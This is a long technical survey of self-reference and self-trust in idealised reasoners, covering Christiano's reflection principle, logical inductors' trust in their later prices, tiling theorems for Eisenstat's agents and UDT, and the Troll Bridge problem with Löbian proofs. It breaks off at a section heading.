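The reflection principle describes the reasoner from outside, so researchers call it the outer reflection principle to distinguish it from an inner one. The inner principle holds if the reasoner itself believes the general statement "for every sentence A and all a and b, if a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr('a < Pr(A) < b') = 1". The outer principle can hold without the inner one, just as a person can be right about their own moods every time without believing that they always are.

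Some coherent functions satisfy the outer principle and give probability 1 to their own coherence. Others give probability 1 to their own coherence and to the inner principle, but violate the outer one. A later impossibility result shows that any coherent function satisfying the outer principle must give probability 0 to the combined claim that it is coherent and that the inner principle holds.

We can see why with G, "the probability of this sentence is below 1". Call the combined claim R, and suppose the reasoner satisfies the outer principle and gives R a probability of 10%. It can repeat the earlier argument that any coherent function satisfying the reflection principle gives G probability 1, which makes G false. The reasoner is therefore certain that G is false if R holds, so it gives G a probability of at most 90%. By the outer principle, it is then certain that this probability is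 below 1. But that claim is G, so the reasoner must give G probability 1, contradicting the 90% limit. The same argument works for any positive probability of R.

So a reasoner that is right about itself, and certain of its own coherence, must also be certain that the reflection principle fails for it somewhere. This defeats a plan that motivated the result. The plan was for the reasoner to start with a small positive probability for its own reflection principle, then gain self-knowledge by repeatedly conditioning on it, but the reasoner must give the principle probability zero.

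Discussing the result, a reader proposed a weaker inner principle with slightly wider bounds. If it also requires only near-certainty, any reasoner that satisfies the outer principle gives each instance probability 1. The difficulty is with the statement about all sentences at once. One participant recalled an unpublished argument by Christiano that even the weaker principle is impossible for small enough margins, but another doubted that the argument covered exactly this version.

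Cieśliński and colleagues find a similar difference between using a rule and stating it. Their systems may reason from a proof of A to "A has probability 1", but they can't contain the principle "if this system proves A, then A has probability 1" for every A. Let X be the sentence "this system proves X, but X does not have probability 1". A system with the principle could disprove X, so it could prove that X has probability 0. Using the principle again, it could then prove that it does not prove X. A system that proves some sentence unprovable has in effect proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do that.

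They leave open a conditional version, in which the reasoner assigns A probability 1 conditional on the system proving A. This is close to what the builder needs, since the builder has to judge an action assuming the successor will find a proof that the action is safe.

### What a logical inductor knows about itself

A logical inductor has much the same kind of self-knowledge, except that an algorithm computes its prices and its margins of error are ordinary numbers that shrink over time.

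Suppose an efficient program can write out a list of sentences, and on day n a logical inductor assigns a probability to the nth one. If that probability is between 60% and 70% by some margin, then the probability the inductor assigns that day to "it is between 60% and 70%" approaches 1 as n grows. If it is outside the range by some margin, the second probability approaches 0. The margin may itself shrink towards zero. *Logical Induction* guarantees nothing for probabilities very close to 60% or 70%, and self-referential sentences end up with probabilities that close to an edge.

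The market version of W is "my price on day n is below 30 cents", with a new sentence for each day. Its price on day n converges to 30 cents, just as the price of the 50-cent sentence converged to 50. The share of true sentences on the list keeps returning to about 30%. If the price looked more than 30% likely to be below 30 cents, traders would buy and push it up. But each day's price is either below 30 cents or not, and the next day anyone with enough computing power can work out which. Christiano's reasoner never resolves its uncertainty this way, because its probability for W is exactly 30% and it can never be certain of that.

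Philosophers disagree about whether to assign such sentences a definite probability. *Self-referential probability* (2016), a doctoral thesis, connects them with situations where someone's confidence in a claim affects whether it is true. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment about such a sentence. A market can't suspend judgment because it has to set a price each day, but a price so close to the threshold that nobody can predict the outcome has a similar practical effect.

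### Trusting arithmetic up to any length

PA can't prove its own consistency, but a logical inductor over PA can come to expect, from experience, that nobody will find a contradiction. For any computable function f, even one that grows as fast as 10^(10^n), the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n grows, provided PA is consistent. The same holds for stronger systems, including standard set theory, if they are consistent.

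A reasoner that assumed every system was consistent until someone found a contradiction would do equally well on this test. But logical inductors can also identify inconsistent systems before anyone finds a contradiction. If a program can efficiently list a series of inconsistent systems, the inductor's price for "system n is inconsistent" on day n approaches a dollar as n grows, even if the shortest contradiction in system n is far too long to find by then.

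The price of the unrestricted sentence "PA is consistent" never approaches 0 or 1. A trader with one dollar could buy a share of "PA is inconsistent" when its price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, spending less than a dollar in total. If the price went to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares. Because PA can't refute the sentence, the theorem-prover would never rule out that each share pays a dollar. The trader would then exploit the market, so the price can't go to zero.

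This leaves a small part of the Löbian obstacle in place. In the limit, the inductor assigns positive probability to "PA proves 0 = 1" and zero probability to "0 = 1". Conditional on PA proving 0 = 1, it would still reject 0 = 1, so it doesn't accept that whatever PA proves is true. But it is confident that no such proof exists within any length it has been asked about, and that may be enough for an agent that only encounters finite proofs. This position is also more sensible than that of the proof-based agents in the previous section, which could keep building successors only by believing that set theory is inconsistent.

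### Trusting later prices

If a detective knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet was the murderer, she should already believe it today. Ordinary probability theory guarantees this for reasoners who learn by observation, because their present beliefs are an average of the beliefs they might come to hold. A logical inductor also changes its mind by thinking, and *Logical Induction* proves a matching result for it. On day n, the inductor has a price for the nth sentence and an expectation of that sentence's price on a later day, such as day 2n. The gap between the two shrinks to zero as n grows. If the market reliably priced sentences at 40 cents while expecting them to reach 60, traders could profit by buying them and selling later.

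Philosophers call the general norm of trusting one's own later beliefs the Reflection principle, which differs from Christiano's principle of the same name. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) surveys the dispute over whether betting arguments support the norm. Critics hold that those arguments assume agents are certain of their own present probabilities. Logical inductors come close to meeting that assumption in the long run, since they learn what their own probabilities are.

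Agreement on average is still weaker than trust. A reasoner might expect its later opinions to average out at today's while thinking that they will be mostly noise. The self-trust theorem excludes this. Let A be the nth sentence, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false, and let E be the inductor's expectation on day n. Choose a threshold p, and let w be 1 if the later price of A is clearly above p and 0 if it is at or below p, with a short ramp in between. Then:

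E(A × w) ≳ p × E(w)

The symbol ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that vanishes as n grows".

For example, let A be the claim that a very slow program outputs 0 on input n. A's price on day n is 40 cents, and the inductor assigns a 30% chance to the price being above 90 cents on day 2n. With p at 90%, the theorem gives a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% that the later price will be above 90 cents and A will be true. So today's probability for A, given that the later price is above 90 cents, is at least 27/30, or 90%. The inductor currently gives A only a 40% chance, but it would defer to a later, better-informed price that made A very likely.

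The ramp keeps the theorem from requiring trust where trust would be a mistake. Let A be "the price of this sentence on day 2n will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, A is false, so an inductor would be wrong to give A 50% on that condition just because its later self does. With a sharp cut-off in place of the ramp, the theorem would require this mistake. With the ramp, w is nearly zero because the later price stays extremely close to 50 cents, so the inequality only compares two numbers near zero. The inductor can therefore trust its later self in general and still predict that its later self will be wrong about a paradox.

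Dividing by E(w), as in the example, is safe only if later confidence is reasonably likely. If a later price above 90 cents has a one-in-a-million chance and the error is one in a thousand, the theorem places no useful limit on the conditional probability. The same weakness let a logical inductor misjudge the ten-dollar bill.

### From later beliefs to later decisions

*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* concludes that there is "no Löbian Obstacle to probabilistic self-trust". This is right about beliefs. Unlike a builder that reasons in PA, a logical inductor can expect its later opinions to be good without trusting a weaker version of itself at each step.

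The theorems are less useful to an agent that has to approve a successor on a particular day, because they hold in the limit and none gives a date from which the errors are small enough for the agent to rely on the results. They also concern the later prices of the same inductor, so they don't directly cover a successor with a new design, the case that made the builder's problem interesting.

Good beliefs don't ensure good choices either. The agent that takes the five forever runs on a logical inductor, and every theorem in this section holds for it, but a rich trader holds down its estimate for the ten. Its later self will still take the five, even though it will assign probabilities to sentences about as well as anyone could ask.

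Christiano's reflection principle has the same gap, as a reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* showed with a version of the five-and-ten problem. Let K be the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 10%", so that K has a probability of 10%. The first option pays 10 if K is false and nothing if K is true, so it is worth 9 on average. The second pays 5. The reader described probabilities that appear to satisfy the reflection principle but lead the agent to take the 5. The agent gives probability 0 to taking the first option and is certain that, given that it does take it, K is more than 50% likely. The first option therefore looks worth less than 5.

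The principle permits this because it fixes the agent's view of its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small margin. The agent is certain that its probability of taking the better option is below any given positive number, but not necessarily that it is zero. A conditional probability is then a ratio of two such tiny quantities, and that ratio can take almost any value. A reply reported a similar problem and concluded that the principle was too weak for agents that compare actions by conditional expected utility.

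Yudkowsky had already said in his announcement that resolving the Löbian obstacle would require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. Logical inductors provide a computable theory with approximate versions of the guarantees. The worked example also needs a rule for acting on a logical inductor's beliefs, and a reason for the agent to keep that rule when it could rewrite it.

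## Declining to rewrite oneself: results for expected-utility agents

A logical inductor comes to expect that its later beliefs will be better than its present ones. We can test whether an agent built on a logical inductor also trusts its later decisions by letting it overrule them in advance. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself today so that tomorrow it pulls the left lever, whatever it would otherwise decide. If it expects to gain nothing from this, it trusts tomorrow's decision. A decision rule tiles if agents that follow it never prefer such a rewrite to staying as they are.

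The builder had to prove that every action of its successor would be safe. An agent that maximises expected utility only needs to expect that its later choice will be at least as good as any it could impose now.

### Handing over control for a few turns

Sam Eisenstat proved an early result of this kind for logical inductors, and a colleague wrote it up in 2018. Eisenstat's agent takes one of two actions on every turn, forever. A known program computes the utility of any complete sequence of actions. On each turn, the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of the sequence made up of its past actions, a candidate action, and "whatever I do after that". It takes the candidate with the higher estimate. Later turns affect the total utility less and less, so Eisenstat measures gains relative to the utility still at stake.

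The agent could instead let some other program, B, choose its actions for a few turns and then take back control. Eisenstat showed that for any fixed number of turns, the expected gain from doing this falls to zero or below as time goes on. For two turns, the argument runs as follows, ignoring errors that vanish in the long run:

1. The agent expects "my own choice" to be worth as much as the specific action it is about to choose. By its decision rule, that action looks at least as good as B's. So the agent sees no gain in handing over one turn.
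2. Suppose B controls today's turn. Tomorrow the agent will face the choice in step 1 again, and it will see no gain in handing over another turn.
3. A logical inductor's present expectations agree with what it expects its later expectations to be. So today, too, the agent sees no gain in handing over two turns instead of one.
4. By step 1, it sees no gain in handing over one turn instead of none, so it keeps control.

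Step 3 turns trust in later beliefs into trust in later decisions. Step 1 needs an assumption that can fail. Suppose a predictor simulates the agent, and the agent gets 1 only if its action differs from the prediction. The agent always gets 0, so it expects 0 from "my own choice". But under the utility program, the other action would have earned 1 every time. Since the agent can't tell in advance which action it will take, it expects about 1/2 from each specific action. If the predictor keeps simulating the old agent after a rewrite, the agent does gain by rewriting itself.

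The 2018 write-up lists nine obstacles to a more general theorem. One is that utility depends only on the actions taken, so the result doesn't cover payoffs that depend on being predicted. The agent can calculate what an untaken action would have paid, so it takes the ten dollars in the five-and-ten problem. In Newcomb's problem, the same calculation treats the contents of the large box as fixed, so the agent ends up with the smaller sum. An agent that used conditional probabilities would avoid this, but its estimates for a long run of actions it rarely takes would be unreliable, because such a run has a tiny probability.

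B also has to be blind, meaning the agent can quickly calculate B's actions in advance. B therefore can't react to its surroundings or to the inductor's prices. This condition excludes successors whose actions the builder can't foresee, which are the ones that made the builder's problem interesting.

The write-up uses the example of a long-distance swimmer to illustrate the restriction to a fixed number of turns. The swimmer is sure that anyone who keeps swimming will reach a distant island, but at each stroke slightly doubts their own resolve to continue. If the island keeps receding, the number of strokes needed may grow faster than the doubts shrink, and the swimmer may sensibly stay ashore.

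*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a follow-up from the same year, uses conditional probabilities and only one-step lookahead. Its proof requires that the agent can copy the actions of any program it might turn into. Suppose the world rewards a certain dance, and the agent has only some of the steps in memory while another program has them all. If the agent can calculate the program's next step, it can perform that step and keep its own decision rule. If it can't, it does better by becoming the other program.

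The follow-up also has the exploration problem. Its proof fails if the agent explores, because the later self then sometimes takes an action that isn't the best. Without exploration, the conditional probabilities that the proof relies on may be nonsense. The proof also assumes that the agent trusts its later estimates even after conditioning on its own action. When a commenter challenged this assumption, the post's author replied that it was meant for facts the later self will have settled. The author expressed less confidence in a more general version.

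### Policies and rewrites

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) allows payoffs that depend on predictions of what the agent would do. It uses updateless decision theory (UDT), because agents using the usual versions of EDT and CDT have an obvious reason to rewrite themselves. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads.

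An EDT or CDT agent that has seen heads refuses to pay, since by then paying only loses money. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average, so the same agent would have chosen to rewrite itself to pay. A UDT agent pays without rewriting itself, because it chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before seeing the coin.

In the paper's model, a policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, where an observation includes whatever the agent remembers. A policy-point is a single entry in the policy, such as "on seeing heads, pay". Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force one or more policy-points. For example, a robot might use a soldering iron on its own circuits so that it will pay on heads. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but forces none, such as only pretending to use the soldering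 iron.

We can therefore turn any policy that includes rewrites into one without them by replacing each self-modifying action with its twin and entering the forced responses directly into the policy. Demski and colleagues call the result the effective policy. To an outside observer, it behaves the same way as the original.

The paper studies two versions of UDT, both proposed by Wei Dai. UDT 1.0, from 2009, chooses an action only for the observation it has actually made. It picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its prior, the beliefs it held before any observation. UDT 1.1, from 2010, compares whole policies and picks the best.

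An experiment with two buttons shows the difference. The experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 considers each press separately and has to guess what it does at the other one. If it gives a 25% chance to the other press being green, then green is worth $2.50 and red is worth $3.75, so it presses red. Red is the better choice whenever that chance is below one third. If the agent makes the same pessimistic guess both times, it presses red twice and gets $5, even though each press is the best choice given that guess.

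### The easy theorem

For UDT 1.1, the paper assumes only that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Every policy that includes a rewrite then has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which includes none. So UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes a rewrite.

The agent has no strict preference for rewriting itself, but it also has none against it, so it could do either. If the act of rewriting lowered expected utility even slightly, the agent would leave its code alone.

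Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation, so no later self does any new thinking that the agent would have to trust. This violates the Vingean principle that the builder also had to respect: an agent can't work out all its successor's choices in advance. The theorem is also unrealistic for any agent that has to think about situations as they arise. UDT 1.0 is more promising because it considers one policy-point at a time and is uncertain about the rest.

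The paper's first theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of the policy's individual actions also looks at least as good. This assumption rules out the two-button problem, and tiling follows in a few lines. But the paper rejects the theorem as an explanation of self-trust, because the agent trusts itself only by assuming, without justification, that its own decisions are good.

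### The main theorem

In the main theorem, the agent has to reason about its later decision without knowing what that decision will be. Each rewrite may force only one response, to one other observation, and that response may not itself be a rewrite. Let m be a self-modifying action that forces the response r, and let m′ be its harmless twin. The proof is a chain of comparisons between expected utilities:

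```
m
  =  m′, given that I respond with r elsewhere
  ≤  the best pair of responses, here and elsewhere
  ≤  the best action here, given that elsewhere I do my half
     of the best pair, whatever that is
  =  the best action here, given that elsewhere I do what looks
     best there, whatever that is
  =  the best action here
```

"The best action here" always means the best action that isn't a rewrite. The chain shows that m is no better than that action, so the agent does not strictly prefer m.

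The first line needs a more detailed version of fairness, in which forcing a response by rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and giving that response anyway. The second line needs no assumption, because the best pair is at least as good as any other pair.

The third line uses an assumption called faith in joint argmax, where "argmax" means the option that scores highest. The agent may not know what its half of the best pair will turn out to be, but it must still expect at least as much from "whatever I calculate to be the best half" as from the best pair it could name.

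The fourth line assumes action coordination, which means the agent is certain that the response that looks best on its own is also the one in the best pair. The last line assumes that the agent knows its own decision procedure. It is certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, so conditioning on this changes nothing. It doesn't need to know what UDT 1.0 will recommend, so the theorem respects the Vingean principle, at least formally.

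Suppose that, in the two-button example, an agent without action coordination can respond to the first request by pressing green and rewiring itself to press green on the second. That is worth $10, while its best ordinary option is worth $3.75. Pressing green both times is best, but red looks best for each press on its own, so the fourth line fails and the agent rewires itself. This in effect moves it towards UDT 1.1.

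### What the assumptions ask for

Any tiling result has to assume some form of fairness. If the world fined every agent that left its code unchanged, any sensible agent would change its code, so no decision rule could tile in every world. The paper compares this to punishing an agent for being written in one programming language instead of another. But some unfair worlds are ordinary. A trading partner might be able to verify a simple hard-wired promise but not the reasoning of an agent that would keep the promise anyway. If the partner pays only for promises it can verify, two agents with the same behaviour get different payoffs, and the agent that relies on reasoning gains by hard-wiring the promise.

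The model also assumes that rewrites always work. The January 2026 *Understanding Trust Project Update* describes a sequel, *Communication & Trust*, in which every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This removes the sharp distinction between ordinary actions and rewrites.

Faith in joint argmax is harder to defend. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose a player has worked out that a particular bishop move tomorrow would win 70% of the time, but gives "whatever I choose tomorrow" only a 65% chance of winning because they fear they will miscalculate. Forcing the bishop move now would raise the player's estimated chance of winning by five percentage points. The assumption rules out this kind of self-doubt, even when it is reasonable.

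An agent that overestimates how good its later choices will be easily satisfies the assumption. It doesn't want to rewrite itself, even though a rewrite might help it. So the theorem shows that the agent approves of its decisions, not that they are good. For example, consider the agent from the five-and-ten problem that expects only 1 cent from taking the ten dollars. By fairness, it also expects 1 cent from rewiring itself to take the ten, so it doesn't rewire itself and keeps taking the five.

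UDT makes this risk more important because it relies heavily on its prior. *Coherent Care*, a 2026 essay by Demski, counts the need for a prior as a real drawback of the theory. An unlucky prior can wrongly make an action look catastrophic, so the agent avoids it and gets little feedback about it, as with the ten dollars. The essay lists three options: making the agent explore, finding another remedy, or accepting the loss because the theory is otherwise good.

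The proof also uses ordinary coherent probabilities, which require the agent to be logically omniscient. This fits badly with the rest of the argument, because an omniscient agent that knows its decision procedure also knows which action it will take, so its expected utility conditional on any other action is again undefined (0/0). The agent therefore has to be uncertain about the results of its own calculations, yet faith in joint argmax requires it to estimate their value as well as if it knew them.

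Some expectations in the proof are also nested inside others, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. Christiano's reflection principle might make this consistent, but no algorithm can compute the probabilities it describes. Demski and colleagues present their results as sketches, which were lightly reviewed. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) report in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that contributors to the first issue reviewed one another's nine workshop papers, with reviewers assigned at random and often to papers outside their expertise.

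### Replacing omniscience with a logical inductor

The natural fix is to run UDT on a logical inductor, but UDT relies on the agent's starting beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had learned from its calculations unless there is a good reason to ignore them.

A version of counterfactual mugging with a coin of unknown bias illustrates the idea. The agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore them and always pay. UDT 1.1 handles both cases correctly without a separate rule for when to learn. Nobody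 has yet found conditions under which an agent treats the results of its own calculations in the same way.

It is also hard to say what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. The paper treats the agent's complete list of prices as the observation, so a policy assigns an action to every possible price list. But a sentence that lists all of a day's prices is far longer than any sentence the inductor prices that day.

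Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian logical induction addresses this. It barely changes the prices of short sentences, and it chooses probabilities for the long sentences that describe tomorrow's price list so that today's price of each short sentence equals its expected price tomorrow. If a sentence costs 40 cents today and will cost either 20 or 70 cents tomorrow, the two price lists get probabilities of 60% and 40%, since 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 40. When tomorrow's prices arrive, the agent can treat the change as an ordinary update on an observation, which is what UDT needs.

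The construction still permits silly beliefs. An inductor can meet its conditions by assigning probability one to tomorrow's prices being the same as today's, so that every change that does occur had probability zero. Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions and conjecture that some version of them would support a tiling theorem, but have not proved this. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier developed a version of UDT for logical inductors, which the paper describes as not very good, and did not get a tiling theorem from it.

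### Small losses on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned 2026 working note with no sign of outside review, tries a different way of removing omniscience. It first notes that, by the chain of comparisons, if faith in joint argmax fails by at most ε and the other assumptions hold, the agent expects to gain at most ε by rewriting itself. In the chess example, ε is five percentage points.

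The note then lets the agent learn the value of each pair of responses over many rounds, using the theory of bounded inductive rationality, in which the agent tests hypotheses about how much reward it can get. It argues that the expected gain from rewriting, averaged over all rounds, goes to zero. Part of this argument requires that the agent's response to one observation carry no information about its response to another (independent branches), and that one action be best whatever the other response is. The two-button problem fails the second condition, because green is best only if the other press is green.

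A weaker condition requires only that the action the agent takes is best whatever its response elsewhere. The agent may then settle on a policy that isn't the best available, and the two-button problem still fails the condition. The note's remaining option is forced exploration, in which the agent tries every pair of responses infinitely often, but in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. The payoffs need no special structure, but their averages must be stable enough to learn. The agent never has to try a rewrite, because fairness makes each rewrite worth the same as an ordinary pair.

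With exploration, the agent can learn that pressing green twice pays $10. But in the note's model, the agent picks both responses from a single table of estimates, which makes it much closer to UDT 1.1 than to an agent whose later self reasons separately. The coordination problem therefore disappears partly because the model no longer has two separate decisions.

An average is also a weak guarantee for rewrites. An agent that maximises expected utility acts on any positive expected gain, so a bound of ε limits how much it expects to gain by rewriting itself but doesn't stop it from doing so. The average can go to zero even if the gain is large on rare occasions, and the agent could change itself permanently on any one of them. The guarantee would be more useful for decisions that the agent can reverse.

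In the project description *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski calls Eisenstat's theorem a limited result and expects probabilistic results to improve. In the discussion below it, Demski says he lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results can be strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. He seems right to set Löb's theorem aside, because it blocks no step in any of these proofs. Even if Löb's theorem were false, the first agent would still rewire itself to press green because it can't rely on its other self to cooperate, and the chess player would still rewire itself for fear of choosing badly.

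## Troll Bridge: an agent that acts on proofs

In Troll Bridge, an agent proves by Löb's theorem that crossing a bridge would end in disaster. The problem originally had no bridge. At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant proposed using the length of proofs to tell genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. Suppose PA has a much shorter proof of "if A, then B" than of "if A, then not B". Garrabrant conjectured that B is then a genuine counterfactual consequence of A, even if A is false.

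For example, let A be "3SAT has a fast algorithm", where 3SAT is a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas. It is easy to prove "if A, then P equals NP", because a fast algorithm for 3SAT would yield one for every problem in NP. Proving "if A, then P does not equal NP" is much harder, because it would amount to proving that P and NP differ. So the conjecture gives the sensible answer whether or not 3SAT has a fast algorithm.

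Garrabrant left "genuine" and "much shorter" undefined because a definition of a genuine counterfactual would already solve the problem. Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture, which they nicknamed the "trolljecture", to be false, but they kept failing to find a counterexample.

### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat soon found one, and presented a simplified version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. It uses this world and agent:

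```
World:
    if Agent = 1:
        if PA is consistent:  return 10
        else:                 return 0
    else: return 5

Agent:
    if PA proves "Agent = 1 → World = 10":  return 1
    else: return 2
```

Both programs check whether a proof of any length exists, so they need a halting oracle. If PA is consistent, action 1 seems to be worth 10. But PA proves that action 1 yields 0.

To see why, suppose the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then World's code implies that PA is consistent, and Agent's code implies that PA proves that action 1 yields 10. PA can also prove that this proof makes the agent take action 1, so PA proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. Since PA is consistent, it can't also prove that action 1 yields 0, so adding the supposition to PA's axioms would not cause a contradiction. PA plus the supposition therefore proves its own consistency, which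 only an inconsistent system can do, by Gödel's second theorem. So PA refutes the supposition, which is the same as proving that action 1 yields 0.

PA has no proof that action 1 yields something other than 0. PA can prove that if it were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would take action 1 and get 0. If PA also proved that action 1 never yields 0, it would therefore have proved its own consistency.

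Garrabrant's conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. Eisenstat found both claims implausible. Even someone unsure what would have happened should be surprised that a theory of counterfactuals gives the less intuitive answer with certainty.

One might object that the conjecture compares two proofs and here only one exists. Eisenstat answers this by limiting the agent's search to proofs of length at most n. The proof that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that action 1 yields 10, by running the agent and finding that it takes action 2. This second proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1.

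*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea by adding "PA is consistent" to the premises before comparing proof lengths. With that premise and "the agent takes action 1", a payoff of 10 follows from World's code in a few steps, while deriving 0 requires proving Gödel's second theorem. The new version therefore gets this example right, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to it too. A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, builds proof length into a variant of logical induction, so that impossible suppositions at least have well-defined consequences.

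### Adding the troll

Abram Demski wrote up the problem in 2019 as *Troll Bridge*. He credited the results to Eisenstat and, less confidently, the story to Benson-Tilsen. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can instead wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing the bridge safely but better than being blown up.

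For an agent that acts on PA proofs, the troll counts the inconsistency of PA as a dumb reason to cross. The agent gets 10 for crossing if PA is consistent and −10 if it isn't. It gets 0 for staying off the bridge.

```
World (with troll):
    if Agent = cross:
        if PA is inconsistent:  return -10
        else:                   return 10
    return 0

Agent:
    for each payoff u in 10, 0, -10:
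        for each action a in cross, stay:
            if PA proves "Agent = a → World = u":
                return a
    return stay
```

This is the best-first agent that takes the ten dollars in the five-and-ten problem. At each payoff, it checks crossing before staying.

### The proof that crossing ends badly

Let D be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". We reason inside PA, noting where the argument relies on either program's code.

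1. (World's code.) PA proves that staying yields 0.
2. Suppose □D, and suppose that the agent crosses.
3. (Agent's code.) If the agent had found nothing good about crossing, it would have reached the proof in step 1 and stayed. So PA proves that crossing yields 10, or PA proves that crossing yields 0.
4. Either result conflicts with D. Since PA proves D as well, it proves that the agent does not cross.
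5. (Agent's code.) A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so PA also proves that crossing yields 10. The agent looks for this proof first, and finding it makes the agent cross. PA can verify all of this, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
6. By steps 4 and 5, PA is inconsistent.
7. (World's code.) The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
8. We have derived "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" from □D alone. So PA proves □D → D.
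9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves D.

If PA is consistent, the agent finds no proof that crossing yields 10 and no proof that crossing yields 0, because either proof would lead to the contradiction in step 6. It finds the proof that staying yields 0, so it stays.

*Troll Bridge* goes from step 3 to step 6 almost directly, and a reader supplied most of the missing argument in the comments. Another reader noticed that the post applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. This isn't valid in general, because Löb's theorem requires PA to prove □D → D outright. We can fix this by dropping the supposition first, as step 8 does, and then applying the theorem, because D already begins with "if the agent crosses".

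### What is odd about the refusal

It makes sense for this agent to stay off the bridge. It acts only on proofs, the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. An agent that had proved nothing about crossing would also stay off.

Oddly, the agent has proved that crossing would be a disaster. PA can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, so we would expect the payoff of crossing to be undecidable in PA too. A program that always crosses, without searching for proofs, gets 10. The agent in the pseudocode instead treats crossing as if it would make arithmetic inconsistent.

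Eisenstat traces the oddity to the inference in step 3, which reasons backwards from the agent's action to the proof search that caused it. The inference is logically valid, but people don't usually reason this way when they ask what an action would bring about. In a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which, we evaluate an action by cutting its links to its causes and following only its effects. An agent that could do this could suppose that it crosses and conclude nothing about what PA proves. Eisenstat's example shows that we lack a good equivalent of this cut for logical facts.

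### Defaults and ties

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* objected that the argument seems to depend on the last line of the agent's code. If an agent crosses whenever its search finds nothing, crossing no longer implies that PA has proved something good about crossing, and step 3 fails.

The last line makes no difference for the agent above, because PA always proves that staying yields 0, so the search ends before the agent reaches that line. The objection does apply to an agent with a less complete search, such as one that never looks for a proof that staying yields 0.

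Demski changes the troll so that it also blows up the bridge if the agent crosses by reaching its last line. Suppose again that PA proves D and that the agent crosses. Either the agent found a proof that crossing pays better than −10, in which case PA is inconsistent, or it reached its last line. It gets −10 in both cases, so PA proves □D → D as before. With this troll, the agent no longer reasons as if it controlled the consistency of PA. But PA still proves that crossing is bad, using a circular argument in which crossing would be a sign of bad reasoning.

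Suppose instead that the agent crosses by default and stays only if PA proves D. This agent fails even without a troll, for the same reason as in five-and-ten. If PA proved that the agent stays, it would also prove D, whose "if" part would be false, and so the agent would stay. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent stays.

The order in which the agent checks the two actions matters more than the last line. Suppose that at each payoff the agent checks staying before crossing. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that staying yields 10, and the agent would stay. So this agent crosses only if PA is consistent. PA proves this from the code, and therefore proves that crossing yields 10. The agent finds that proof, crosses, and gets 10.

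The agent would miss this proof only if it first found a proof that staying yields 10. Combined with step 1, that would give a proof in PA that the agent crosses, and therefore that PA is consistent. Gödel's theorem rules out such a consistency proof. A reply in the comments sketches an argument that the agent refuses to cross whatever the search order. If the agent considers staying first, however, the sketch shows only that PA proves itself inconsistent, which is weaker than PA being inconsistent and doesn't trigger the troll.

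A different troll can stop this agent too. This troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses even though PA proves that it won't cross. Steps 1 to 4 show that this happens if PA proves D and the agent crosses, so we can skip steps 5 and 6, and the order of the search no longer matters. Benja Fallenstein had already described a world with this structure, and *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* mentions that example as another counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture.

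So whether an agent gets across the bridge depends on fine details of its code and of the troll's rule. Demski considers this a flaw in the agent. If it reasons sensibly only with certain defaults, its designer needs a way to choose the right defaults in advance, and Demski doubts there is one.

### A chicken rule in the search order

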